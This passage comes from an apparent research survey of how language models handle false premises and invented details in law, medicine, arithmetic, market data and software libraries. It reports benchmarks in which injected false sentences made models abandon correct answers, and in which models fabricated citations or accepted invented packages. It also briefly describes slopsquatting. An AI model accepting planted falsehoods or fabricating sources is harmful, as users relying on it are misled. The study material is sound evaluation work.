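Taranukhin and Shwartz list compliance with a false premise as one of eight kinds of legal failure. They argue that a grader should label whether a reply answers, narrows the claim, asks for facts, warns, abstains or corrects the premise, and that a reply can have several labels. These labels would have distinguished the different ways Llama 2 passed. They tested the labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their trial does not measure how often current models accept a false dissent.

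### Search tools and a fictional judge

Companies that sell legal research tools have used retrieval-augmented generation to reduce errors. Their tools search a legal database for documents related to a question and pass them to a language model, which writes a reply based on them. The model can then read a decision to find out who dissented, instead of having to remember. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such products in the spring of 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 without a database.

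In an early trial, Ask Practical Law AI received a question that wrongly assumed Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. The tool failed to correct the premise and added more false information about the case. The trial took place before the final set of questions was compiled, so the example is not part of the study's results.

The final set has 202 questions, of which 22 contain a false premise:

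- Ten ask for a case that reached the opposite conclusion to a real one. One asks for a Colorado case holding that people who represent themselves can be awarded attorney's fees.
- Ten ask for a case that supports something absurd, such as charging a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.
- Two ask about the career of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional.

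The Colorado question is a hybrid probe because it attaches an invented ruling to the courts of a real state. The two Wilgarten questions are the closest to wholly invented probes, but two questions are too few to give a useful rate. Roger Miner published remarks on "Clerks of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Jr." in 1989, so Wilgarten could have appeared in a model's training data as a minor fictional character.

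When asked for notable opinions by Luther Wilgarten, an invented judge, Lexis+ AI falsely linked him to *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case from the Eastern District of Virginia. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, though the tool's own summary seemed to credit it to another judge, Ellis. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the search found this case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short order uses the word "judge" nine times. This kind of search engine returns the closest matches even when nothing in the database answers the question.

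A model can also invent part of a real legal text from material it found in a search. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a late claim. Magesh and colleagues think the tool took this idea from a 1996 bankruptcy decision it had retrieved and wrongly attributed it to the Rules.

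### Why the search tools handled false premises well

Despite the Wilgarten reply, the tools did better on false premises than on any other category of question. Each of the three commercial products gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the 202 questions, and Magesh and colleagues could trace no more than 6% of any product's errors to agreeing with the user. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the false premise. For example, when asked for a case showing that negligence by the government can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can do so but negligence cannot. Ask Practical Law AI also made few false statements in this category, but mainly because it declined to answer most of the questions.

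GPT-4's success is surprising, because an earlier version had accepted 69.1% of false dissents at the Supreme Court. The newer version had also been told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which should have made it less likely to abstain. It may have been a better model, but the questions were also easier in at least two ways.

Many invented legal claims conflict with general legal knowledge. A model can reject the theft of sunlight without knowing every case on theft, because it knows what theft is. But an invented dissent by Ginsburg is plausible in itself, so the model needs to know something about that particular case to reject it.

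The wording is different too. The Colorado and sunlight questions both begin "I'm looking for a case", which someone can say without assuming that the case exists. Someone who asks what Ginsburg argued in her dissent assumes that she wrote one. A model can answer the first kind of request by saying that it found nothing, but it has to contradict the user to answer the second properly.

Magesh and colleagues also graded false-premise questions more generously than the others, counting a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. A failed search is a reasonable basis for doubt, but the different grading makes this category harder to compare with the rest.

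### Articles that a statute does not contain

Statutes allow a cleaner test than court cases because a researcher can read the whole text and confirm that a provision is missing. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) used this approach with two data protection laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43 articles, one of them repealed. The GDPR appears all over the web, while the Saudi law is newer and much less discussed.

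Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law and put all 120 in both Arabic and English. For each law, 24 control questions ask which article covers a real topic, such as the right to have data erased. Another 18 ask for an article that does not exist. The remaining 18 ask whether a named article covers a named topic, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest.

Most of the questions with no valid article are hybrid probes. Some attach an invented rule to a real law, such as fixed compensation of 500 euros or a five-year limit on keeping data. Others ask which article of the Saudi law grants a right that exists only in the GDPR, such as the right to move personal data from one company to another.

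Alrajeh tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which are all free to use. The prompt told the models to rely only on the actual articles of the law and explicitly allowed them to reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure. A wrong article number therefore could not be the result of a format that required one. But the models could also infer from this option that some questions might have no answer, which they could not infer from an ordinary user's question.

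The results for the two laws were very different. The ranges in the table cover the three models, and the other figures combine them.

| Result | GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right article for a real topic | 94–100% | 6.5–40% |
| Named a wrong article for a real topic | 0–6% | 60–77% |
| Abstained when no article was valid | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Fabricated answers, all question types | 8 | 82 |

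The models answered nearly all the questions about real GDPR articles correctly, so their high abstention rate on the GDPR was not due to general caution. For the Saudi law, they supplied an article for 48.4% of the questions that had no valid one. They did even worse on topics that the Saudi law does cover, where each model named a wrong article at least 60% of the time. The models therefore did not know which article contained which rule, and the invented rules can't be the main reason for the errors.

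Asking about Saudi law in English instead of Arabic made almost no difference. When no article was valid, models fabricated one in 30.0% of replies in English and 31.0% in Arabic.

### Near misses in the Saudi law

The models' wrong answers about the Saudi law were plausible. When a topic did have an article, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one. The models also wrongly cited some articles for many different subjects. They wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people about the use of their data, 12 times, and Article 7, on consent, 10 times.

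Fifteen replies concerned rights that have a well-known article in the GDPR but none in the Saudi law, such as the right to move data between companies (Article 20 of the GDPR). A model that confused the two laws might have reused the GDPR's number and cited Article 20 of the Saudi law, but none did this. The false citations are therefore harder to catch, because an ordinary reader has no reason to doubt a number that belongs to the right law.

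The study's highest fabrication rate came from questions about deadlines that the Saudi law leaves to separate regulations. One such deadline gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach. The question asks which article of the law sets it, and the right answer is that none does. Models named an article in six of the nine replies to these questions (66.7%), which is a small sample. The mistake is milder than inventing a rule because the deadline is real and binding, so someone who relied on the reply would know how quickly to act but would cite the wrong document.

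Two of the four replies about the repealed Article 32 described its supposed content. Alrajeh counts these as fabrication by definition, because the article no longer has any content. But a model might have learned the original text before the repeal, in which case its description would be outdated rather than invented. Telling the two apart would require comparing the replies with the old text.

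The same problem can affect articles that are still in force. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai case in which a woman claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her sister died. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the relevant section did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. A test about the content of a statute therefore needs to specify a date, since the premise that this section covers siblings is false for the 2014 case but true for a death today.

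### False pairs and stated confidence

Alrajeh also used mismatched pairs, for example by asking whether Article 20 of the GDPR covers data breach reporting. Models accepted the false link in 19.2% of 52 replies, correctly rejected it in 63.5%, and did neither in the rest.

On the matching control questions, where the link was true, models confirmed it in 57.7% of replies. They were three times as likely to say "yes" to a true link as to a false one, which shows some knowledge, but far from enough to rely on. Alrajeh gives these figures only for the two laws together. Separate figures would be useful, because the large gap between the laws on other questions suggests that most of the errors may concern the Saudi law.

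The models' own confidence estimates barely distinguished fabricated citations from correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.91 for fabrications and 0.95 for correct answers. The models rated their confidence at 0.8 or higher for 91.1% of the fabrications, so ignoring answers below that level would remove few of them. It works much better to check the cited article against the model's claim, which takes little effort for a statute of 43 articles.

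### The better-known law was safer

These results complicate the claim that a real anchor raises fabrication. Both laws are real, and models presumably recognise the GDPR more readily. If recognition alone made them answer, they should have fabricated more when asked about missing GDPR articles than about missing Saudi ones, but they fabricated far less. The models could name the right GDPR article for nearly every real topic, so they were also in a good position to detect when a topic had none.

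The Saudi law is more like Andrej Karpathy in the experiment on Claude. The models had enough information to treat it as a data protection law with the usual kinds of article, but not enough to say what each article contained. Bang and colleagues suggested a similar pattern for places, with false acceptance highest for moderately famous ones. A partly known anchor may be riskier than a famous or obscure one.

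Two statutes are not enough to establish this. They differ in age, length and original language as well as fame, and any of these differences might affect how well a model learns a statute. Alrajeh also did not ask about a wholly invented law, such as the data protection act of a made-up country. If models had abstained more often on that than on the Saudi law, it would suggest that a real name does some harm, but they might have made up articles for it just as often.

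The samples were also small, because limits on free use meant that Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned replies, including 55 of 240 from Gemini. The questions ran in random order, so the missing replies should not bias the comparison between the two laws. The abstention rates of 89.3% and 50.0% are based on 118 replies in total, which the percentages imply were 56 about the GDPR and 62 about the Saudi law. That is enough to be confident that the gap is real, but too few to measure its size precisely.

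### Laws that models invent without being asked

In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Taranukhin and Shwartz describe, lawyers filed cases and quotations that ChatGPT had made up, and the court sanctioned the lawyers. The most notorious legal fabrications, including these, did not begin with a false premise from the user. Studies that count such citations show what models invent when the prompt does not supply the citation.

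*NitiBench+* gives the largest count for statutes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models 500 problems based on Thai court decisions and asked for a verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that applied. They looked up each cited section in a collection of every version of every section of Thai statute law. When working from memory, the models cited nonexistent law 19,815 times. Of these citations, 16,209 (82%) named a law that is not in the statute book, and the other 3,606 named a real law but a section it does not have.

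Only the second group pairs a real law with an invented section. Most of the invented laws came from two small models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which invented 44.3% and 53.0% of the sections they cited, so the counts do not show that models in general are four times as likely to invent a law as to add a section to a real one. The counts also do not show how these models would respond if a user asked about a nonexistent section of a real law, because no question in the test did so.

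The best models almost never invented a citation. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes from memory, and all of them exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. They did much better than the models of 2023, some of which accepted most of the invented court cases they were shown, although those cases were American and are not directly comparable with Thai statutes. A version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra training on legal text still invented 11.1% of its citations, compared with 14.9% for the original.

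Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted a citation as invented only if the law or section did not exist. Their count would therefore exclude the most common error in the Saudi study, which was citing a real article that covers something else. They measured citation accuracy separately by comparing the cited sections with those the court had relied on. The best model scored only 0.60 from memory, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the shortfall is harmless, because the leading models often cited related sections that the court had not mentioned.

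Models seem to have more trouble with court decisions than with statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers, and marked 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws as false. The check covered content as well as existence, so a real precedent with a false quotation counted as an error. The gap fits the difference between open and closed inventories, since courts keep adding decisions while a code has a fixed set of articles. But models may also see each article far more often in training than each decision.

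Giving the models the text of the relevant laws lowered every model's error rate in the Japanese study. In the Thai test, a search tool cut the leading models' invented citations to zero or nearly zero, but several small models never used the tool and kept inventing sections. In both studies, the models had to find a law that fitted the facts. A user who asks what a nonexistent article says, by contrast, supplies the law and the article number, and a model that never invents citations might still accept a false one from the user.

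## A realistic medical record or text with one invented detail

Doctors and patients who consult a chatbot often describe a whole case, with symptoms, test results and medicines, instead of asking about one named thing. When one detail is invented, its anchor is the rest of the case, which is ordinary medicine that the model has little reason to doubt. The user may not ask about the invented detail, so a model can go along with it without having to describe it.

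### A laboratory test that does not exist

In 2025 Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues gave six chatbots 300 medical queries, each with one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". It reports fabrication rates of 50% to 82%, depending on the chatbot. One reply described the non-existent Helkand Disease as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea".

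Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* warns that one misleading phrase can produce a confident and entirely wrong answer. Omar, one of the researchers, told HealthDay that adding a one-line warning to the prompt greatly reduced the fabrications.

A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found the same two things with GPT-5. It inserted one invented detail into otherwise standard cases, and GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The prompt added no medical knowledge, so GPT-5 must already have been able to avoid the invention in most of these cases, but it did not do so until asked to be cautious. A fair test of such a warning would also need rare but genuine laboratory tests as controls.

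### What only the user can know

These tasks differ from a question about *The Rainmakers* because the prompt supplies the detail as part of a report. "The patient's serum neurostatin is high" implies that the test exists, which is a matter of public knowledge, and states that this patient had a high result, which only someone with the chart can know. A model has to accept claims of the second kind to help with any case, and it may treat the whole sentence as the user's own report.

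Real records also contain abbreviations, local names and new tests that seldom appear in training text, so flatly denying that a test exists would often be too strong. It would be better for the model to say it does not recognise the test, ask the user to check the name, and advise on the rest of the case. A model could also ignore the invented result without saying so, which is safer than interpreting it but does not alert the doctor to a mistake in the record.

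The measure in the GPT-5 study combines two errors, one more serious than the other. A model may accept the invented detail and repeat "serum neurostatin: high" in a summary, or it may go further and make up which disease a high result points to. A doctor who acts on that explanation could treat the wrong illness.

### False advice in discharge notes

A larger study by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used false advice instead of invented terms. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries, and also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios that doctors wrote. One altered summary told patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Milk and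 the illness are both real, so this is closer to a mismatched pair than to an invented test.

The models accepted false information in about 32% of cases overall and almost 47% when it was in a discharge summary, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. (That article and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* both count 20 models, while Mount Sinai counts nine.) Open Source For You describes the misinformation as the same in both settings, but the discharge summaries and the Reddit posts were separate collections with different falsehoods. A popular myth has also probably attracted many corrections that a model could learn from. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a real record makes a falsehood more convincing. A clean test would put the advice about milk in a discharge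 summary and in a Reddit post and compare the replies.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on the effect of a claim's source. The study added a false sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. A program picked one of three framings for the sentence: a neutral statement, a patient's belief, or an authority such as a guideline or discharge note. Because the framing did not depend on the question, a difference between framings is easier to interpret than one between Reddit and hospital records.

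Their main measure counts only questions that a model had answered correctly without the false sentence:

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{\text{right before}} .$$

Across 11 model configurations, models abandoned an average of 51.5% of their right answers, and 69.5% for sentences that appeared to come from an authority. Mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning was the most accurate on the original questions, at 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its right answers. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning started at 81.3% and abandoned 36.1%.

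These results complicate the idea that knowledge protects a model from a false premise, as it seemed to do for the GDPR, because the model had just given the correct answer in every case where it abandoned one. The added sentences may have been effective because many introduced an exception or a new threshold, which a model can accept without rejecting the general rule. Some of the changed answers may also have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged the original answer still correct after the addition in only 84.3% of reviews.

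Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which a false sentence supported each wrong option and a true sentence supported the right one. Attack success fell to 18.7%, far lower than with a single false sentence alone, and accuracy recovered to 70.5%, almost its original level.

When the case includes a scan, the model can check the premise against it. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes a test in which prompts assumed an abnormality in 320 imaging studies that had normal reports. The failures included detailed accounts of disease on normal scans. A model that makes this error contradicts the scan it was given, whereas one that accepts "serum neurostatin" could check the term only against what it learned in training.

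### An invented detail or an invented subject

None of these studies tests whether an invention is harder to catch inside a realistic question than on its own. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, come closest. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 25 were otherwise realistic clinical questions containing an invented detail, such as a non-existent brace system named among real ones or a false reference credited to a real author. In another 20, the invention was the subject of the question.

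The models gave what Allaf and Ozcan call clinically consequential replies to 24.8% of the embedded inventions and 29.0% of the invented subjects. The small difference is only weak evidence that a realistic setting has little effect on whether models detect an invention, because the scoring makes the comparison unreliable. A reply counted as consequential mainly if it described a non-existent treatment protocol or concept at length and without hedging, while a detailed account of an invented paper did not count, however confident it was.

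The rate therefore depends heavily on which inventions each set contains. Of the 31 consequential replies to embedded inventions, 28 came from eight questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth. Another eight questions, about cases and landmark studies, produced none because the rules excluded false citations and invented people. To isolate the effect of the setting, the researchers would have had to ask about the same invented measurement in both settings.

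A simpler count of both sets together shows that the models seldom expressed doubt. A search for 36 kinds of hedging phrase found none in 175 of the 225 replies to questions with an invention. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged most often, in 42.2% of its replies, and Llama 3.3 least often, in 8.9%. A list of phrases is a crude measure of doubt, though, and might miss a reply that simply says no such measurement exists.

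### A birthplace and a price

The medical studies show that models accept invented details, but not which kinds they accept most readily. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, varied whether the model could use the invented detail to reach an answer.

The test used school arithmetic problems with a new question attached. In one problem, a character called Jones has 14 items, and no price is given. When a model was told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, it replied that it could not determine the total because there was no financial information. When it was told instead that Jones sells each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 without comment. Neither detail has any basis in the problem. The price is usable, but Madiraju calls the birthplace inert because the model can't calculate anything from it.

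Four small open models responded to 150 questions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of replies that flagged the question as unanswerable and the percentage that gave an answer. The two can overlap, since a model may express doubt and then answer anyway.

| Model | Flagged, inert detail | Flagged, usable detail | Answered, inert detail | Answered, usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
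| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |

All four models flagged usable details less often, and each difference was statistically significant. But the exchange about Jones is more extreme than the averages. Even when a usable price was available, three of the four models flagged the question more often than not.

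The steps of the calculation probably explain this. To find a total, the model needs a number of items and a price. If it has only a birthplace, it can't do the multiplication, which exposes the gap. With a price of $3, every step works, and the model would have to check where the $3 came from as a separate task. In Madiraju's terms, the models check whether they have enough information, not whether it is valid.

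The same mechanism could operate in a medical case. A model could base a diagnosis on a high result from an invented test, whereas a missing result would be an obvious gap. A model can likewise base an answer on an invented title like *The Rainmakers*.

Madiraju's objection to this reading is the most important one: a question that begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3" can mean "suppose that he does", and $42 is then the right answer. Nobody had told the models to reject facts missing from the original problem. The experiment therefore shows what triggers a check by default, but it doesn't show that the models fail when a user asks them to check.

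Two other results are harder to excuse this way. When Madiraju ran a similar test on reading passages, models sometimes claimed that the passage stated the invented fact, which goes beyond supposing it for the sake of argument. Gemma 4 E2B reached the right answer 97.9% of the time when a partly worked solution was missing one number from a late step, but only 34.5% of the time when the step had a wrong number instead, although it could have checked that number against the problem. Across all such tests, it flagged only 34% of the wrong numbers.

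The experiment also contains a small test of anchoring, which Madiraju does not discuss. In half the questions the invented detail concerned a person in the problem, as with Jones, and in the other half it concerned someone the problem never mentions. All four models flagged a usable detail less often when it concerned a person in the problem, by 5 to 9 percentage points. For inert details the difference was only 1 or 2 points. This fits the idea that models accept an invention more readily when it is attached to something established. But a price charged by someone outside the problem is also less relevant to the total, which is a good reason to question it. The characters are also familiar only from the problem, not from training.

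Asking models to check a question's premises does not always help. When Madiraju told Gemma 4 E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 39.2% on answerable questions and from 30% to 5% on contradictory ones it should have rejected. GPT-5 responded much better to a warning about invented medical details, but it is a far larger model and the prompts were different.

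### Market data with nothing true in it

A credible context might make a model accept an invented detail because the other details are true or because the context looks realistic overall. Aggarwal (2026) separated these two explanations in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* by replacing the true details as well.

Twelve models acted as an analyst's assistant and received questions such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. Nobody can reliably predict this, so the right choice was to decline. The models could also search the web or commit to a forecast. Aggarwal used 24 combinations of an asset and a date, and showed each model four versions of the market data:

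- The thin panel had real prices and a few real indicators.
- The full panel added more real indicators of trend and momentum, and a label for the state of the market.
- The partly scrambled panel kept the real prices and label but took six indicators from an earlier date for the same asset.
- The wholly false panel took the prices and label from another date too, and made all the figures consistent with one another.

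| Panel | Commitment, all 12 models | Commitment, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full, real | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Partly scrambled | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Wholly false | 36.8% | 40.3% |

Aggarwal sometimes describes 24.5% as the rate with no panel, but the paper's methods define that condition as the thin panel. The rise to about 37% is therefore the effect of adding indicators to a panel that already had some.

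Fuller panels led to more forecasts, whether the numbers were true or not. To support the claim that truth made no difference, Aggarwal used an equivalence test. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference may simply have too little data. An equivalence test sets a margin in advance, here 5 percentage points, and asks whether the evidence rules out any larger difference δ in either direction:

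$$-5 < \delta < 5 .$$

The whole 90% confidence interval for δ has to fall inside the margin. The partly scrambled panel differed from the real one by +0.7 points (interval −2.1 to +3.1) and the wholly false panel by −0.8 points (−4.5 to +2.7), so both pass.

The averages hide large differences between models, however. Four models never committed on any of the first three panels, and three nearly always did. Their decisions hardly changed between panels, so they pull the average difference towards zero. Among the seven models whose decisions varied, the interval for the partly scrambled panel ran from −3.6 to +5.4, which narrowly fails the test. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for most of the effect, committing 11 points more often on the partly scrambled panel than on the real one.

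For those three models, a mixture of true and false data was more effective than data that was all true or all false. Real details may make an invented one more credible, but three models and 24 events are too few to establish this. The wholly false panel showed no such excess, and Aggarwal leaves open whether partial scrambling has a distinct effect.

The effect evidently did not depend on the real prices, since it persisted without them. This is not very surprising, because the false figures were plausible, consistent and dated after the models' training, so a model had no way to detect them. The answer to the question was also unpredictable even with the real figures.

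All four panels also kept the name of a real asset, including the one whose figures were all invented. In an earlier experiment with 40 cases, models committed 54.0% of the time with a full panel for the right asset, 6.5% with no data, and 3.5% when the panel visibly belonged to a different asset. How often they committed therefore depended on whether the data was about the asset in the question, even though they could not tell whether the data was true.

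Commitment is also a milder fault than fabrication. A model that gives Bitcoin a 52% chance of rising has committed to a forecast but invented little. In the 40-case experiment, the 54.0% rate drops to 7.5% if a forecast must be at least 15 percentage points from 50% to count.

As with GPT-5, changing the instructions made a large difference. When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether anyone could know the answer, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. With the first instruction, the models usually judged the question unpredictable, and after saying so they made a forecast just 0.4% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B's replies about invented festivals showed a similar gap between judging a question and answering it.

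## A real software library or company with an invented feature

Aggarwal's models had learned nothing that could expose the false market data. Inventions in software are easier to catch. A library is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use, and it contains a definite set of functions, so a computer can confirm that one is missing. A tester can make up a whole library, or add a made-up function or version number to a real library, and compare how models respond.

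### A function that pandas does not have

*Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of invented code, gives the example of `remove_nulls()`. Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, has no such function, but the name sounds like a way to delete rows with missing values.

Suppose a user asks how to clean a table of visitor numbers with pandas's `remove_nulls()`. This is a hybrid probe, with pandas as the anchor and the function as the invented part. A model that goes along with it might write:

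```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Lima", "Hobart"], "visitors": [120, None]})
clean = df.remove_nulls()
```

Python loads pandas and builds the table (a "DataFrame") without trouble, then stops at the last line:

```
AttributeError: 'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'remove_nulls'
```

A good reply would explain that the function doesn't exist and suggest `dropna()`, which does the job. Other inventions lead to other errors:

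| Invented thing | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function in a real library | `df.remove_nulls()` | AttributeError |
| Option for a real function | `df.dropna(fill="mean")` | TypeError |
| Component of a real library | `from pandas import NullCleaner` | ImportError |
| Version of a real library | `pip install pandas==97.0` | The installer finds no matching version |
| Whole library | `import tarrabeck` | ModuleNotFoundError |

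Every row is a hybrid probe except the last, which is wholly invented. Python raises most of these errors only when it reaches the faulty line, so an invented feature in a rarely used part of a program can go unnoticed for a long time. Java and Rust check function names before a program runs.

### Invented, outdated or not installed

An error shows that the installed software lacks something, but not that the model made it up. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) reports that models used non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of their responses to ordinary programming tasks. But some of the paper's examples involve real code. `tf.Session()` worked in older versions of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and `numpy_indexed` is a real package that the test computer apparently lacked. The rates therefore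 probably include some outdated code. In two of the three test sets, more than a third of the inspected errors came from tasks that didn't clearly specify the input or output.

Looking the name up is safer. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a tool that turns the official specification of Android, Google's phone software, into a table of every class and its functions, including inherited ones. The tool then checks a function just by looking it up in the table.

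For whole packages, the equivalent lists are public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. These are complete at any given moment, but anyone can add to them. Attackers can register a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting. A developer who follows a model's advice to install that package then gets the attacker's code and sees no error.

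Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, shows that the lookup needs care. The study checked each name in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all four checks agreed. It also compared the date of each existing package with the date the model wrote the name, because a name registered later was still an invention when the model wrote it. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months. An earlier version of the study wrongly counted 26 correct import statements as inventions, because a package's name can differ from the name programmers import, as with `scikit-learn`, which is imported as `sklearn`.

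### 270 requests that no program can satisfy

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) put invented software directly into the user's request. Their benchmark has 270 tasks that a model should refuse or question. The tasks come from 12 families, divided into 24 subcategories, and cover Python, C++, Rust, Go, Java and JavaScript.

Five of the families involve a fictional named algorithm, network protocol, library or part of one, language feature, or compiler setting. The other seven contain requests that cannot be fulfilled, covering impossible speed or accuracy claims, contradictory constraints, imaginary hardware, distributed systems, security, formal proofs about programs, and machine learning. Therefore, only some of the tasks are hybrid probes.

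The benchmark also has 91 control tasks, each made by changing an impossible task just enough to make it possible. For example, a request to use the non-existent Rust package `rand_constant_time` becomes a request to use `subtle`, which is real. This is a better control than most studies of invented entities have, because the rest of the request stays the same.

A program checked the packages in the replies against registries, and Claude Opus judged whether each reply went along with the impossible request. Its verdicts matched human labels on 82% of a 138-task sample. In the first version of the study, 12 open-weight models fabricated in 60% of their replies and refused in 27%. In the rest, they avoided the planted problem without mentioning it. None of the models wrongly refused a control task. The current version covers 17 models, and its figures imply an overall fabrication rate of about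 54%.

In the first version, fabrication rates ranged from 26% for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 90% for the much older CodeLlama 7B. About a fifth of the fabrications came with a warning that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but the model still wrote the code. Among the three models that fabricated least, that share was 43%. GPT-OSS 20B did something similar with invented events.

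The wording of a request mattered too. In the current version, models fabricated 64% of the time when the user wanted an example for internal documentation, and 43% when the user was learning the language. Dasu and colleagues suggest that the first wording implies somebody has already approved the task. But each wording was used with different tasks, only 23 to 32 per group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

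### Whole packages and parts of packages

The fabrication rates for invented software varied greatly between languages. The table gives percentages of replies. "Crate" is the Rust term for a package.

| Invented thing | First version, 12 models | Current version, 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 98 | 94 |
| Rust crate | 89 | 87 |
| Go package | 70 | 63 |
| Python module | 66 | 63 |
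| Java API (a class or function) | 40 | 33 |

The highest rates are for whole packages. Some of the lower rates are for types of invention that can belong to a real library, such as `numpy.quantum`, an invented module of NumPy. A real anchor may help models notice the invention, but each row also covers a different programming language. An anchor also does not guarantee a low rate. The current version gives a rate of 76% for invented C header files, and the benchmark's example of one, `openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h`, attaches an invented file to the real library OpenSSL.

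The paper by Dasu and colleagues does not settle whether models accept invented packages more readily than invented functions. A proper comparison would need both in the same language. The current benchmark has suitable items, including invented functions in standard libraries (the ones that come with a language) and invented versions of real packages, but the paper charts the rates by subcategory without stating figures for either group. The groups can also be small. The first version had only 12 invented npm packages and 10 invented crates, so a few convincing names could change a rate considerably.

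Some of the invented packages also borrow real names. The made-up crate `serde_ultra` is named after Serde, a real Rust library for converting data between formats. Asked to use `serde_ultra`, DeepCoder 14B explained how to install it, then used a function from the real `serde_json` and described it as "provided by the optimized serde_ultra crate". This resembles summarizing Percival Everett's real novel *James* under the invented title *The Rainmakers*. A test of wholly invented packages should use names that don't suggest a real library.

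Dasu and colleagues propose that models do best in the languages most common in their training data. This doesn't easily explain npm's place at the top of the table, since JavaScript is one of the most widely used languages. The number of real packages may matter more. PyPI and npm hold millions, so a model can't have learned them all, and an unfamiliar name could easily be real. Java's standard library has only a few thousand classes, so a model has a better chance of noticing that an invented class isn't one of them.

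Models rarely invent packages when they choose the packages themselves. Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each, none of which contained an invented name. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. Every model invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones; for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 5.1% and 1.7%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but apparently a model that rarely invents package names can still fail to question an invented one supplied by the user.

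*Delulu* tests models as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed one element in real code, such as a function name or an import, and other models had to accept the original and reject the altered version. In the first round, GPT-5.2-Codex judged both versions correctly for 77% of invented functions and 56% of invented imports. Erfanian and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the original ran and the altered version failed with the expected error. On this final set, Claude Opus 4.5 judged both versions correctly for 92.1% of all pairs and 83.4% of those with invented imports.

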